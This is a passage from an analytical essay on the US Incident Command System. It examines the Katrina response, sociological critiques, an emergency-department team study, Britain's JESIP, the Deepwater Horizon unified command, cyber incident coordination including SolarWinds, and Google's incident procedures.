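The strongest evidence for those who blame poor implementation is the lessons on 30 August and the contrast with Mississippi. DHS had given federal agencies until October 2005 to comply fully with NIMS, and states until October 2006, so neither deadline had passed when Katrina struck. The office responsible for spreading NIMS nationwide had fewer than ten staff and relied largely on online courses, with some sessions as short as 15 minutes. Its director, Gil Jamieson, defended the slow timetable, saying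 that police still thought of ICS as a fire service system and health workers were unfamiliar with it, so both needed time.

The contrast with Mississippi isn't a clean test, though, because officials there had trained more, had just worked together on another hurricane, and faced a different disaster. Training also would not have resolved the confusion over the two federal posts, because the National Response Plan itself created a "lead" official without the authority to lead and a coordinating officer whose duties overlapped with the lead official's. Honoré's command was separate because Directive 5 had kept military forces under the Secretary of Defense, not because people didn't know the system.

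Moynihan puts the size of the disaster first. FEMA sent 11,000 lorries of water, ice and meals, more than three times as many as for all the hurricanes of 2004 combined. Shelters in Louisiana housed more than 146,000 people. He cites a count of more than 500 organisations in the response. If 500 organisations dealt with one another directly, they would form almost 125,000 pairs. A single command post would cut this to 500 contacts, but that is still a lot to coordinate. If each assistant handled five organisations, the liaison officer would need 100 assistants, and those assistants would need supervisors.

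The size of the storm explains why the telephones failed and probably explains much of the shortage of supplies, which affected Mississippi even though its command was working. FEMA was also in poor condition before the storm. Its national response teams had shrunk from between 125 and 175 people after the 2001 attacks to about 25, and 15 to 20 per cent of the agency's jobs were vacant. In 2005 it asked for $80 million to improve the teams, and DHS refused. A stronger FEMA would have had more people to send, though it would still have struggled.

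The size of the disaster is a much weaker explanation for the unnecessary declaration, the unused annex or the cancelled plan at the Superdome. The first two were decisions made in Washington, far from the flood. Landreneau told his officers in New Orleans to stop planning, so he could evidently reach them. Someone could presumably have told FEMA as well.

Louisiana is therefore poor evidence against ICS as a way of organising people at the scene, because the state barely managed to set it up. But judging the system only where responders made it work would exclude every failure. Federal policy required ICS for incidents of any size, so a fair test of that policy has to include whether people can set it up after losing their offices, telephones and many of their colleagues. Responders in Mississippi did so with outside help, recent practice and some changes to the design.

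### What changed afterwards

Moynihan points out that none of the reviews after Katrina questioned the basic idea of ICS, and that it remained central to federal policy. The White House made 125 recommendations and the inspector general made 38, mostly about plans, staff, training, communications and supplies.

Congress passed the Post-Katrina Act in 2006 to bring preparedness and response together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework*. DHS had been separating the two by putting preparedness in a new directorate outside FEMA. The law also required DHS to replace the National Response Plan, and its successor, the National Response Framework, took effect in March 2008.

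The problem of who leads the federal response was harder to fix. DHS made some changes to the old plan after Katrina, but the trade publication Domestic Preparedness pointed out that the Principal Federal Official still could not direct other federal officials. The public and politicians expected this person to be in charge, but the plan still limited the job to coordination.

Carwile wanted each governor to have a separate Federal Coordinating Officer, rather than one federal official running operations in several states. A body above these officers would settle competing claims on resources and keep Washington informed, and he suggested area command as a starting point. His view came partly from his own experience. He dates the appointment of a Principal Federal Official to 3 September, four days later than the Senate committee does, and says it did not affect his work at first. But after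 Allen took over Carwile's legal post on 21 September, Carwile went on doing most of the job with much less certain authority.

Howitt and Leonard proposed that governments create a forum outside ICS where elected leaders could settle priorities during a disaster, alongside the commanders who carry them out. It might have given Blanco, Nagin and federal officials a place to argue about the troops and the buses, but it could not have made them agree.

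Two more hurricanes, Rita and Wilma, struck the Gulf Coast that autumn. Moynihan says the federal response to Rita, which came ashore on 24 September, was more active, and treats this as evidence that officials had learned from Katrina. Howitt and Leonard see weaknesses in the responses to both storms, although these were less demanding than Katrina. Both assessments may be right, since officials who had just been through Katrina would have sent help faster but had had little time to train anyone. Neither response is evidence about the 2006 law or the 2008 framework, which came later.

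## Why would a common structure help strangers work together, and what do critics say?

After Katrina, many agencies in Louisiana used ICS titles without forming one organisation, so common terms are not enough by themselves. Defenders of ICS argue that well-defined roles can largely make up for people not knowing each other, as long as they learn the roles beforehand. A group of American sociologists has argued since at least 1990 that ICS relies too heavily on command. The two sides have mostly studied different kinds of real emergencies.

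### How a role stands in for acquaintance

Colleagues who have worked together for years know who is careful, who needs reminding and who tends to exaggerate. Strangers at an emergency have no time to find this out. Roles partly substitute for this knowledge, because everyone knows what the holder of each role can and must do. A crew leader who runs short of fuel at an unfamiliar camp can go to the logistics section and expect help, whether the logistics chief comes from the Forest Service or a county roads department.

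Valentine and Edmondson (2015), in *Team Scaffolds*, call this kind of coordination "deindividualized". People work out what to do from one another's roles, without knowing one another's strengths and weaknesses. Earlier researchers had found it among firefighters, trauma staff and film crews. Even with defined roles, people still have to talk and adjust to events. A role also helps only if both people understand it in the same way and its holder is competent. A logistics chief who has never learned the job is worse than none, because the crew leader will waste time waiting for the fuel.

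The best-known account of ICS's flexibility is Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts's 2001 study of a fire department that used it. ICS has the fixed titles, ranks and written procedures of a bureaucracy, and organisation theorists generally expect bureaucracies to cope badly when conditions change fast. Bigley and Roberts wanted to explain why the department still coped well with fires.

Bigley and Roberts gave three reasons. Firefighters could switch from one structure to another as the fire changed. If a roof collapsed, a crew that had been spraying water could join a rescue group under a different supervisor, and everyone would know what the change meant. Crews could also improvise, as long as they kept to their role and the commander's purpose. Finally, firefighters worked at keeping a shared picture of the incident, so that each person understood the immediate task and how it fitted with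 what others were doing.

In the doctoral dissertation *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, Chang (2015) concludes from this study that the hierarchy can be reliable in complex situations because it is adjustable. But the firefighters all belonged to one department, with its own training and habits, so the study is better evidence that a hierarchy can be flexible than that it can help strangers work as a team.

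Experienced users tend to praise the more rigid parts of the system. Chang reports that in Cole's research, senior users in California credited the predefined hierarchy, uniform terms, modular structure, incident action plan and span of control with improving coordination. These users knew the system well, but most had presumably built their careers in it.

### Four pods in an emergency department

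Valentine and Edmondson studied the emergency department of an American hospital they call City Hospital. The staff had clear roles but often did not know one another. They worked staggered shifts, so the group on duty changed constantly.

Before a redesign, any free nurse could take the next patient's chart from a counter, start the work and put the chart back. Any free resident (a junior doctor) then took it, followed by any free attending (a senior doctor). This was meant to match each patient with the first person available. But treatment requires a lot of discussion, and a doctor might share six patients with six different nurses. Staff often did not know which colleagues were treating the same patient, or where to find those colleagues.

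The hospital then divided the department into four "pods", each with its own beds, computers and supplies. One attending physician, one or two residents and usually three nurses staffed each pod, and new patients went to the pods in turn. Managers assigned staff to pods more or less at random. A pod's entire staff could change within five hours, and some people introduced themselves only after an hour of working together.

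Valentine and Edmondson call the pod a "team scaffold", a stable structure that helps a changing group behave like a team. It has a clear boundary, a set of roles that together can do the whole job, and shared responsibility for the result. In interviews, one attending said, "You cannot hide from the pod," and staff described agreeing on priorities, telling one another what they had finished, chasing late work and helping colleagues who had fallen behind.

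The researchers also analysed records from the six months before the redesign and the twelve months after it. The records covered 620 staff and 42,595 provider-days (a provider-day is one person's work in a 24-hour period).

| Daily average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 251 | 321 |
| Staff | 75 | 81 |
| Hours a patient spent in the department | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Colleagues with whom each person shared patients | 17.1 | 12.8 |
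| Patients shared with each colleague | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Patients spent about three hours less in the department, a fall of nearly 40 per cent, even though patient numbers rose 28 per cent and staffing only 8 per cent. Deaths in the department, which were rare, did not change significantly. Valentine and Edmondson attribute 38 per cent of the time saved to each person having fewer colleagues to deal with.

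Nurses and doctors knew their roles just as well before the redesign, when the department was so slow that a national benchmarking group treated it as an outlier. So besides clear roles, staff needed to know which few people they were working with and what they were jointly responsible for. Similarly, a division on a large fire has a boundary on the map, a supervisor and a few teams with one stretch of fire to control.

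The pods also had a drawback. Staff could see every pod's queue on the computer and joked about the "Pod Wars", and some said nurses had become less willing to help outside their own pod. Division supervisors could presumably become just as reluctant to give up a borrowed fire engine, which is one reason to have an operations chief above them.

The result is hard to apply directly to ICS. The study covered one hospital, with no other for comparison, and a department that starts unusually slow has more room to improve. The redesign also standardised nursing assessments, laboratory work and discharge papers, and added software alerts for patients who had waited too long. The statistical model accounts for earlier trends, training and extra staffing, but it cannot separate the effect of the pods from that of these new procedures.

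The staff also worked in one building for one department, and hospital policy or the law already set much of what nurses and doctors do. Valentine and Edmondson contrast this with product development, where engineers and designers must combine their knowledge to solve a problem. Teams drawn from several professions have had more mixed results in product development. An emergency that nobody has seen before may resemble that kind of work more than the work at City Hospital.

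### The case for coordination

The sociologist Dynes (1995), in *Preparedness Planning*, criticised a military model of planning, which treats an emergency as chaos for commanders to bring under control. He proposed a problem-solving model based on continuity, coordination and cooperation. He thought planners should treat families, firms and local groups as resources rather than as problems.

Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, makes the argument more fully. He drew on about four decades of research, including work by the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, which began its studies in 1963. Researchers had found that most people in disasters keep up their family and work responsibilities as far as they can, survivors do most of the early search and rescue, and most organisations function about as well as they do on an ordinary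 day. Planners who favour command and control, he wrote, tend to assume instead that victims will panic and that local organisations will stop working, so a strong authority has to replace them.

If so, a central authority has much less disorder to put right than planners expect. It also has an impossible task, because many organisations with their own powers have to act at the same time. Quarantelli wrote that "control is not coordination", and defined coordination as mutually agreed cooperation on particular tasks. He thought planners worried more about who was in charge than the question warranted in a disaster. He named ICS as a current example of the mistake and called its adoption by some American agencies "faddish".

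Quarantelli also thought that disasters differ from everyday emergencies in kind as well as size. In a disaster, organisations suddenly have to deal with far more strangers than anyone expects. Canadian researchers counted 346 organisations at the site of one large fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990. Habits that work in everyday emergencies can also cause problems in a disaster. An ambulance crew is right to rush the victim of a car crash to hospital, but if every crew does the same after an explosion, they may fill one emergency room while others have space.

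This challenges FIRESCOPE's principle that agencies should use the same system every day. Daily use teaches people the titles and forms, but it may also teach them to treat a disaster as a big house fire. The designers could reply that ICS prescribes how to organise a response, not how fast to drive. That is a fair reply, but people learn both in the same years on the job.

Quarantelli sorted the groups that respond to a disaster into four types, based on whether their tasks and their internal relationships are familiar or new. The examples below illustrate each type.

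| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing relationships** | Established: police directing traffic | Extending: a building firm clearing rubble to reach survivors |
| **New relationships** | Expanding: a relief charity that takes on hundreds of volunteers | Emergent: neighbours who form a search party |

The police fit easily into ICS, and the building firm usually can too. The search party is harder to fit in because it has no home agency, and its members may have spent hours pulling people out of the rubble before a liaison officer hears of it. Quarantelli regarded a response that involved only established organisations as a sign of poor management.

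He wrote that volunteers who turn up alone are usually more trouble than help, so managers might encourage clubs, neighbourhood associations and religious groups to volunteer together and then deal with their leaders. An incident commander could easily agree to this approach. In Oklahoma City, commanders found outside helpers easier to use when they came through one representative.

### Eight disasters, then nine

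For his criticism of ICS, Quarantelli cited a 1990 article he had written with Dennis Wenger and Dynes. According to Chang, they reviewed eight disasters and interviewed local responders from different backgrounds. They found that information was lost each time command passed from one officer to another between operational periods. They also thought the system gave too much weight to fire departments and isolated everyone else. They argued that many private organisations and some public ones were very unlikely to put themselves under a fire department's commander, even on paper.

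Fire agencies designed ICS for themselves, so unsurprisingly others found it foreign. The federal government has since required every profession involved in emergencies to learn it, which has probably weakened the criticism about fire departments. The requirement weakens the criticism about private organisations less, because a company that receives no preparedness grants has little reason to take the course.

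Buck, Trainor and Aguirre were less critical in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006). They examined nine disasters to which FEMA had sent its urban search and rescue task forces, which look for people in collapsed buildings. They thought ICS could be useful in a range of emergencies, but called it "a partial solution" whose success depended on the incident and the organisations involved.

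Buck and his colleagues found that ICS works best when its users already form a community, when the work is routine to them, and when few new groups and practices arise during the response. These conditions hold for a search team that knows its job and its neighbours, but not for a city where residents, churches and boat owners are organising their own rescues. They also doubted that the model would suit reconstruction, recovery or work to reduce future risks, and concluded that the attempt in NIMS to make ICS a comprehensive principle of disaster management would probably not succeed as intended.

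Moynihan's case studies point to similar conditions. But all nine disasters in Buck and colleagues' study were serious enough to need federal rescue teams, so the study, like Moynihan's, offers little evidence about small incidents, where ICS should work best.

### What defenders can answer

Unified command is a partial answer to the charge that ICS replaces cooperation with orders, because its members must agree on objectives. This comes close to coordination as Quarantelli defined it. But the group has to stay small, so most of the 346 organisations at the Canadian fire would have been left out of it and would have depended on a liaison officer to pass on what they knew.

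Chang tested the charge by reading the rules, using a distinction that Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker drew from a study of twenty industrial firms in England. Mechanistic organisations depend on hierarchy and fixed rules, which suit stable conditions, while organic ones depend on communication and cooperation and adapt better to change. Burns and Stalker saw these as two ends of a scale, so an organisation can combine them.

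Chang coded two official ICS documents and three online courses, and found elements of both types. He identified nine decisions that push a response towards one type or the other, such as the choice between a single commander and unified command. He then interviewed 28 people to learn how responders make such decisions in the field. He concluded that the hierarchy leaves more room for cooperation than its critics had seen. Chang warns that having followed the system as a fire officer may have biased him in favour of its mechanistic side.

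On this reading, a commander who mostly gives orders and one who mostly negotiates can both be following ICS. That weakens the claim that the system is rigid by design. It also makes ICS harder to judge, because two responses that use it may have little in common.

ICS is designed to solve some of the problems that Quarantelli lists. He says that senior officials often work until they are exhausted and that their successors then lack vital information, partly because nobody wrote it down. ICS has fixed shifts, a planning section that keeps records, and a briefing at each change of command. Wenger and his colleagues were probably right that handovers lose information, but exhausted commanders lose it too. Quarantelli also describes disputes over new tasks, such as large-scale searches or the burial of many dead, and over areas where jurisdictions overlap. It is hard to see how people could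 settle these disputes without asking who is in charge.

The two sides differ less on planning, and most of what Quarantelli recommended would have been familiar to FIRESCOPE's partners. He wanted communities to plan for disasters in general rather than separately for floods, chemical accidents and nuclear accidents, with one organisation coordinating that work. He also recommended joint meetings, drills and mutual aid agreements.

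Stambler and Barbera, who wrote the history of FIRESCOPE's design work, defend the system very differently. In *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System*, they argue that later revisions weakened the original design. Fire agencies adapted the system as their work on wildfires became more routine, and the revisions merged or simplified some positions without preserving all their tasks.

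Stambler and Barbera describe losses in information sharing and in planning beyond the next operational period, including contingency planning, which means working out in advance what to do if the main plan fails. A fire crew that goes home after three days can manage without much of this, but people running a response that lasts for months cannot. Stambler and Barbera therefore think the modern system has too little structure in some places, while the sociologists think it has too much.

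This account might explain some recurring failures, such as plans that were out of date before crews could use them. A contingency plan would at least have given those crews a fallback. But the original design was for severe wildfires in one region. Nobody can know whether the missing positions would have helped in a hurricane, or whether untrained staff would have left them empty too.

### Britain's approach

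Britain has tried to solve the same problem without a common organisation chart. The police, fire and ambulance services each keep their own chain of command. Each has commanders at strategic, tactical and operational levels, which many responders call gold, silver and bronze. Since 2012 a national programme, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), has set out how these commanders should work together.

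JESIP's five principles are that commanders should meet in one place as soon as they can, communicate in plain language, coordinate by agreeing on priorities, reach a joint understanding of the risks, and share the same picture of the incident. To support these principles, JESIP provides a decision model and a common format for the first report from the scene, which covers details such as the exact location, the hazards and the number of casualties. Commanders using the model gather information, assess the risks, consider their legal powers and options, then act and review what happened.

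JESIP differs most from ICS below the level of the commanders. Under ICS's unified command, one operations chief directs the responders from all agencies. Under JESIP, a fire officer directs firefighters and an ambulance officer directs paramedics, and the two officers stand together and talk. This requires much less of each service, and it avoids the objection that other professions have to submit to a fire commander. Britain also has far fewer emergency services than the United States, so there are fewer commanders to bring together.

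But JESIP depends on the commanders meeting. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. The principles required the commanders of the three services to meet at the scene, but they did not, and the first firefighters reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. The public inquiry severely criticised the services' failure to work jointly. A set of principles needs as much practice as an organisation chart. The services had had nearly five years to learn JESIP, and their failure still looks much like New York's in 2001.

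### Measurement and testimony

Researchers have argued about ICS for more than thirty years with rather little data. Jensen and Thompson reviewed the research in 2016, examining each study's questions, theory, sample and methods. They called the literature "scant, but widening", and found that it suggested the system "may be limited in its usefulness". Their caution is appropriate because a review cannot be much stronger than the studies it covers.

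Much of the evidence is testimony. Chang found his 28 interviewees by asking people to suggest others, a sensible way to reach busy commanders, but one that tends to select people who know one another. *Emergency incident management*, a study of fire and emergency services in Australia and New Zealand, asked how satisfied staff were with their version of the system and whether it left them flexible enough for unpredictable incidents. Their answers can help a service find problems, but they are not evidence that satisfied staff put out fires sooner.

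Bailey's dissertation set out to compare incident management teams, whose members train together, with groups that apply ICS ad hoc. Its outcome measure was how effective responders thought the response had been, and members of such teams are not neutral judges of that. Wildfire Today described a study of three wildfires in the western United States that examined whether people who knew one another beforehand communicated more often and more effectively. This bears more directly on how strangers cooperate. However, neither study includes a group working under a different system, and neither do the comparisons within the 2003 fires and at the Pentagon.

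The hospital study has much better measurements than any of these, with time-stamped records from before and after a change, but it concerns a theory that would explain why ICS works, not ICS itself. The studies of ICS rest mostly on interviews, observation and the researchers' judgment.

Chang points out that defenders often describe daily operations, while critics write about disasters such as hurricanes Andrew and Katrina. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) attributes the conflicting verdicts to the scale of the disaster, how people carried out the system, and disagreement about what kind of system it is. A firefighter who says ICS works and a sociologist who disagrees may both be accurately describing what they saw.

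A fair test would compare responses to emergencies of similar size, speed and difficulty, some under ICS and some under another arrangement. Researchers would choose the outcomes in advance, such as how long responders took to reach casualties or how often two agencies filled the same request for help. They would also have to define appropriate use beforehand, because Moynihan credits the model with remarkable success "when used appropriately".

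Ordinary incidents would be the easiest to study first, because there are so many. A region that changed its command arrangements could compare its dispatch records from before and after the change, as Valentine and Edmondson did with patient records, and use an unchanged neighbouring region as a control. The results would do little to settle the disagreement, though, because most critics already accept that ICS can handle routine work.

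Researchers could simulate unfamiliar emergencies and randomly assign teams of strangers to ICS or to a looser arrangement such as Britain's. If the true difference between the two is *d* standard deviations, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² teams under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A difference of half a standard deviation would require 63 teams under each arrangement, or 1,260 people in teams of ten. A difference of one standard deviation would require 16 teams under each, or 320 people.

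Those numbers are large but not impossible for governments that already train many thousands of responders. Participants would need equal training in whichever arrangement they used, because Americans who have taken FEMA's courses would otherwise have an advantage under ICS. A simulation with teams of ten would leave out the hundreds of organisations and uninvited helpers that Quarantelli thought made disasters different. Researchers could represent some of them with actors who offer help, give false reports and make their own demands.

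## Can it work when private companies hold the equipment and the knowledge?

Public agencies owned most of the engines, helicopters and radios in the emergencies described so far. In an oil spill, the company that caused it usually has the ships, engineers and technical drawings, and US law gives it a place in the command. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 was the largest test of this arrangement. In a cyber incident, the government depends on companies just as heavily but has much less power to tell them what to do.

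The Deepwater Horizon was a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, 45 miles offshore. It exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and sank two days later. Oil flowed from the well, 5,000 feet below the surface, until 15 July. More than 47,000 people, 6,400 vessels and 120 aircraft took part in the response, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010). Admiral Thad Allen, who wrote the report, had taken over from Michael Brown during the response to Katrina.

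### The responsible party

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the act and the National Contingency Plan, the federal rules for oil spills, the company behind a spill is the "responsible party" and has to clean up the oil and pay for the damage. For an offshore rig, this is the company that holds the lease or permit for the area, so BP was the responsible party even though Transocean owned the rig. The government deliberately keeps little cleanup equipment of its own. It requires companies to arrange for crews and equipment in advance and checks their plans.

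The responsible party joins the unified command alongside a federal and a state on-scene coordinator. No member outranks the others in FEMA's version of unified command, but in an oil spill response the federal coordinator, a Coast Guard officer for spills at sea, makes the final decision in a dispute. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff draft that the members of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling had not endorsed, interprets the rules this way. If a spill seriously threatens public health or welfare, the federal coordinator must direct the whole response.

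The staff give two reasons for including the company. It may know its own equipment better than anyone else, and if it pays the bills as they arrive, the government does not have to sue for the money later. By 19 September 2010 BP had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on the response. It had also put $20 billion into a trust fund for claims and environmental damage.

At the end of April the government declared a "spill of national significance", a category it had never used before, and Allen became the first National Incident Commander. He dealt with the White House, governors and the press and tracked down scarce equipment, so that officers on the Gulf could run the cleanup. His job was mostly multiagency coordination, but he could also give BP orders, and he issued 17 directives about stopping the flow. That authority came from his other job as head of the Coast Guard, which he left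 on 25 May. After that, he could direct BP only because Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, delegated part of the authority back to him.

### Who controlled the well

The Coast Guard in theory approved everything BP did at the well, but BP controlled the underwater robots, which were the only way to reach the wellhead, and all the ships moving above it. The command post for this work was in BP's Houston headquarters. Some Coast Guard officers told the commission's staff that they had been more like observers during BP's first attempts to stop the oil. One said that BP spent five days trying to activate the blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well, before serious work began on a containment dome.

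The Coast Guard knew how to deal with oil on the surface but not a mile below it. The federal government was unprepared to oversee work at that depth, according to *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, published by IADC, an association of drilling contractors. The industry was not much better prepared, because its only proven way to contain a deepwater blowout quickly was to close the blowout preventer.

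BP had some good reasons to keep control. Having too many ships above the well was dangerous, and a movement of a few feet could ruin an operation. But its control meant that scientists who wanted video or samples from the well had to get them through BP.

The government gradually found its own experts. Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, went to Houston with scientists from the national laboratories. At first they mostly gave advice, but from about the beginning of June they reviewed BP's plans before Allen approved them, and eventually they could veto those plans. The government also consulted engineers from other oil companies. The National Contingency Plan had given the Energy Department no role, so the government took about six weeks to improvise a group that could assess BP's proposals for Allen.

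BP had less control over the cleanup on the surface, though its employees worked throughout the command structure. IADC also reports that they sometimes supervised Coast Guard staff. This is normal under ICS, which gives each job to the best-qualified person regardless of employer. To people watching on television, the polluter probably appeared to be in charge.

### How much oil?

The U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011) traces how the official estimate of the oil flow rose about sixtyfold between April and August 2010.

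| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 |
| 28 April | 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 by mid-July |

BP had a financial interest in a low estimate of the spill because the civil penalty depended on the number of barrels. The commission's staff put the penalty at up to $1,000 a barrel, or $3,000 for gross negligence. At 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days, the maximum penalty would be $435 million at the lower rate. The government's final estimate was about 4.9 million barrels, which would raise the maximum to $4.9 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one. BP disputed that estimate. In 2015 a federal judge set the figure at 3.19 million barrels, after deducting the oil BP had collected.

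The review found no evidence that anyone had deliberately underestimated the flow, and attributed most of the error to the difficulty of taking measurements at that depth. That judgment now looks too generous to BP, which agreed in November 2012 to plead guilty to obstructing Congress and admitted that it had withheld documents and given false information about the flow rate.

The government also made mistakes. In late April its ocean scientists gave a range of 5,000 to 10,000 barrels a day, but the Coast Guard told the press that the flow could be "as much as" 5,000. A month later, the Interior Department presented 12,000 to 19,000 as the full range, though scientists had meant it as a cautious low estimate. On 31 May researchers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution used sound to measure the flow and got 59,000. The official range did not reach that level for another two weeks.

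Responders said the low flow figures made no difference to skimming, burning and work on the beaches, because they had assumed the worst. The review mostly accepts this but identifies three effects underwater. One was on "top kill", BP's attempt in late May to plug the well with heavy mud. Engineers thought it would fail if the flow was above 13,000 barrels a day. The official figure was still 5,000, and the attempt failed.

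Crews were also injecting dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, at 8 to 10 gallons a minute. That was about right for 6,200 barrels of oil a day at the intended ratio of 1 to 20. For 60,000 barrels a day they would have needed almost 90 gallons a minute, though the Environmental Protection Agency might not have allowed so much. The third effect was on storage. On 9 June BP planned to have the capacity to collect 25,000 to 38,000 barrels a day by mid-July, which was well below the true flow, and had to revise the plan within days.

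BP's response plan had to include a worst case, so a much higher number had been available from the beginning. The review recommends that responders work from the worst case in the company's plan until someone has a reliable measurement. This would sometimes waste equipment, but it would remove any advantage a company might get from delaying the measurement.

### Partner or culprit?

At first BP and the Coast Guard held joint press conferences, as was usual for spills. On 29 April a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner", and Napolitano immediately corrected her, saying, "They are not our partner!" By early June the joint conferences had stopped, and Allen was briefing the press alone.

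This may have reassured the public, but it made the unified command harder to run. The U.S. Coast Guard review found that commanders who had worked side by side moved to separate rooms and met only for briefings. It also found that BP and Coast Guard staff had worked well together, with no evidence of collusion. A retired Coast Guard admiral led the review and oil industry representatives advised it, so a sceptic would not find this conclusive.

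In a poll in late May, 60 per cent of adults thought the government was responding badly. President Obama then promised to triple the federal staff and equipment. Coast Guard officers believed they were already using everything they had, but they produced a regular report called "Status on Tripling". Many of the extra people had no ICS training, and the review did not find that they had made the response more effective.

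Allen called the result the "political and social nullification" of the national plan. Much of the public never accepted that a polluter should help run the cleanup. State and local officials expected the arrangement they knew from hurricanes, in which the states lead and the federal government supports them. All five Gulf governors took over as their state's on-scene coordinator at some point. BP added to the confusion in early May by giving four states $25 million each, outside the unified command. Some of the money went on boom, the floating barriers that hold back oil, which left less boom for the command to send where it thought it was most needed.

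Better exercises might have prevented some of this. In 2002 officials in New Orleans rehearsed a well blowout about 80 miles from Macondo, but no mayors or parish presidents took part. No cabinet members joined another national exercise in March 2010, a month before the explosion. Much as in Katrina, the government also had two overlapping lead roles, Allen's under the oil spill rules and Napolitano's under Directive 5.

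Many responders told the review team that ICS had worked as intended, but the review rates their overall competence in the system as poor. The daily action plans often ran to more than 100 pages and were almost useless in the field, so some local branches wrote their own. The staff answering requests for information from Washington and the press grew so much that responders called the work "feeding the beast". The review also criticises appointing several chiefs to one section to represent BP, the Coast Guard and the state. Carwile had praised a similar arrangement in Mississippi after Katrina, but it paired only two governments and did not include a company responsible for the disaster.

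### Cyber incidents

The government has no comparable power to direct a company hit by a cyberattack. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) sets out how federal agencies should organise their own response, dividing the work into "lines of effort" that run at the same time.

| Line of effort | Main work | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigate the attackers and disrupt them | Justice Department, through the FBI |
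| Asset response | Help victims protect their systems, and find others at risk | Department of Homeland Security |
| Intelligence support | Analyse the threat and share what is known | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| The victim's own affairs | Keep operating, and deal with customers, regulators and the press | The victim |

If hackers shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the FBI would look for the hackers while Homeland Security staff helped secure the network. The hospital would decide which operations to postpone and what to tell patients.

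The lead agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public health. Companies may join the group when appropriate. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the president's cybersecurity coordinator chair of a separate Cyber Response Group, which coordinates policy.

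Agencies in a Unified Coordination Group keep control of their own people and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise, and they have no common operations chief, so the group is not a unified command despite its name. The directive also gives the government no new power over companies. Federal responders generally let the victim decide when to warn other companies and the public. If the government must make its own statement, it should coordinate with the victim as far as possible.

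The Department of Homeland Security published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in December 2016 to put the directive into practice. The plan is a strategic framework and does not include instructions for responders on the first night of an attack. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, released a draft revision for public comment in December 2024.

### SolarWinds

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had entered its network through Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, had hidden malicious code in routine updates. About 18,000 customers received an infected update. The hackers then broke into far fewer of them, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

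The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a Unified Coordination Group, with support from the National Security Agency. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products, but it could only advise companies to do the same. The government had learned of the attack because FireEye chose to report it.

Secrecy hindered information sharing even within the government. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators in February 2021 that federal contracts had prevented his company from telling one agency that hackers had attacked another. Microsoft had to tell each agency separately and ask it to inform the others. A Unified Coordination Group is meant to give agencies a common picture of an incident, but here Microsoft knew more than some agencies about which agencies were affected.

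The government can sometimes act on private computers with a court's permission. In April 2021, after a separate attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software, the FBI got a warrant to remove the hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned servers. This worked because the code was easy to identify and remove. A warrant would not have helped the FBI repair SolarWinds's software, because only SolarWinds could do that quickly.

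Congress has mostly tried to make it legally safer for companies to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits if they share technical signs of an attack with the government or one another. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and that November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026. Short extensions like this slow down sharing in an emergency, because a company's lawyers have to check whether the protection still applies before engineers can send anything.

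A 2022 law goes further and requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. But this requirement depends on detailed rules from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing them.

### Incident commanders in software companies

Many software companies already use a simplified form of ICS when their services fail. Google based its procedure on ICS and described it in *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by its engineers about keeping large services running. An incident commander assigns the work and keeps any job that nobody else has taken, as under NIMS. An operations lead directs the repair, and only the operations team may change the system. Another person sends out updates, and a planning lead handles longer-term matters such as ordering dinner, arranging handovers and recording temporary changes.

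Google also kept the formal transfer of command. The outgoing commander explicitly hands over the job and stays on the call until the new commander accepts. Google advises engineers to declare an incident early, for instance if they need a second team, if customers can see the fault, or if the problem remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated work.

The team does without much of the rest of ICS. It has no finance section or safety officer, and planning handles most of the logistics. Instead of writing a plan for each 12-hour period, the team keeps one shared document that several people can edit at once. This suits an outage, in which conditions may change every few minutes and the planning cycle that could not keep up with the 2003 fires would be even less useful.

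Google's procedure also has no equivalent of unified command, because everyone involved normally works for Google. They can see the same data, and a senior manager can settle disputes between teams. The procedure is therefore good evidence that engineers find ICS roles useful, but not that rival companies and a regulator could use them together. Each might arrive with its own incident commander, as many agencies did in New Orleans after Katrina.

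### Orders and facts

The oil rules treat the company as the source of the harm, so the government can give it orders and make it pay. The White House cyber directive treats it as a victim, whose privacy and business interests responders should respect. SolarWinds was both, because hackers broke into its systems and then used its product to reach its customers. Those customers probably would not have wanted the government to let SolarWinds decide when to warn them.

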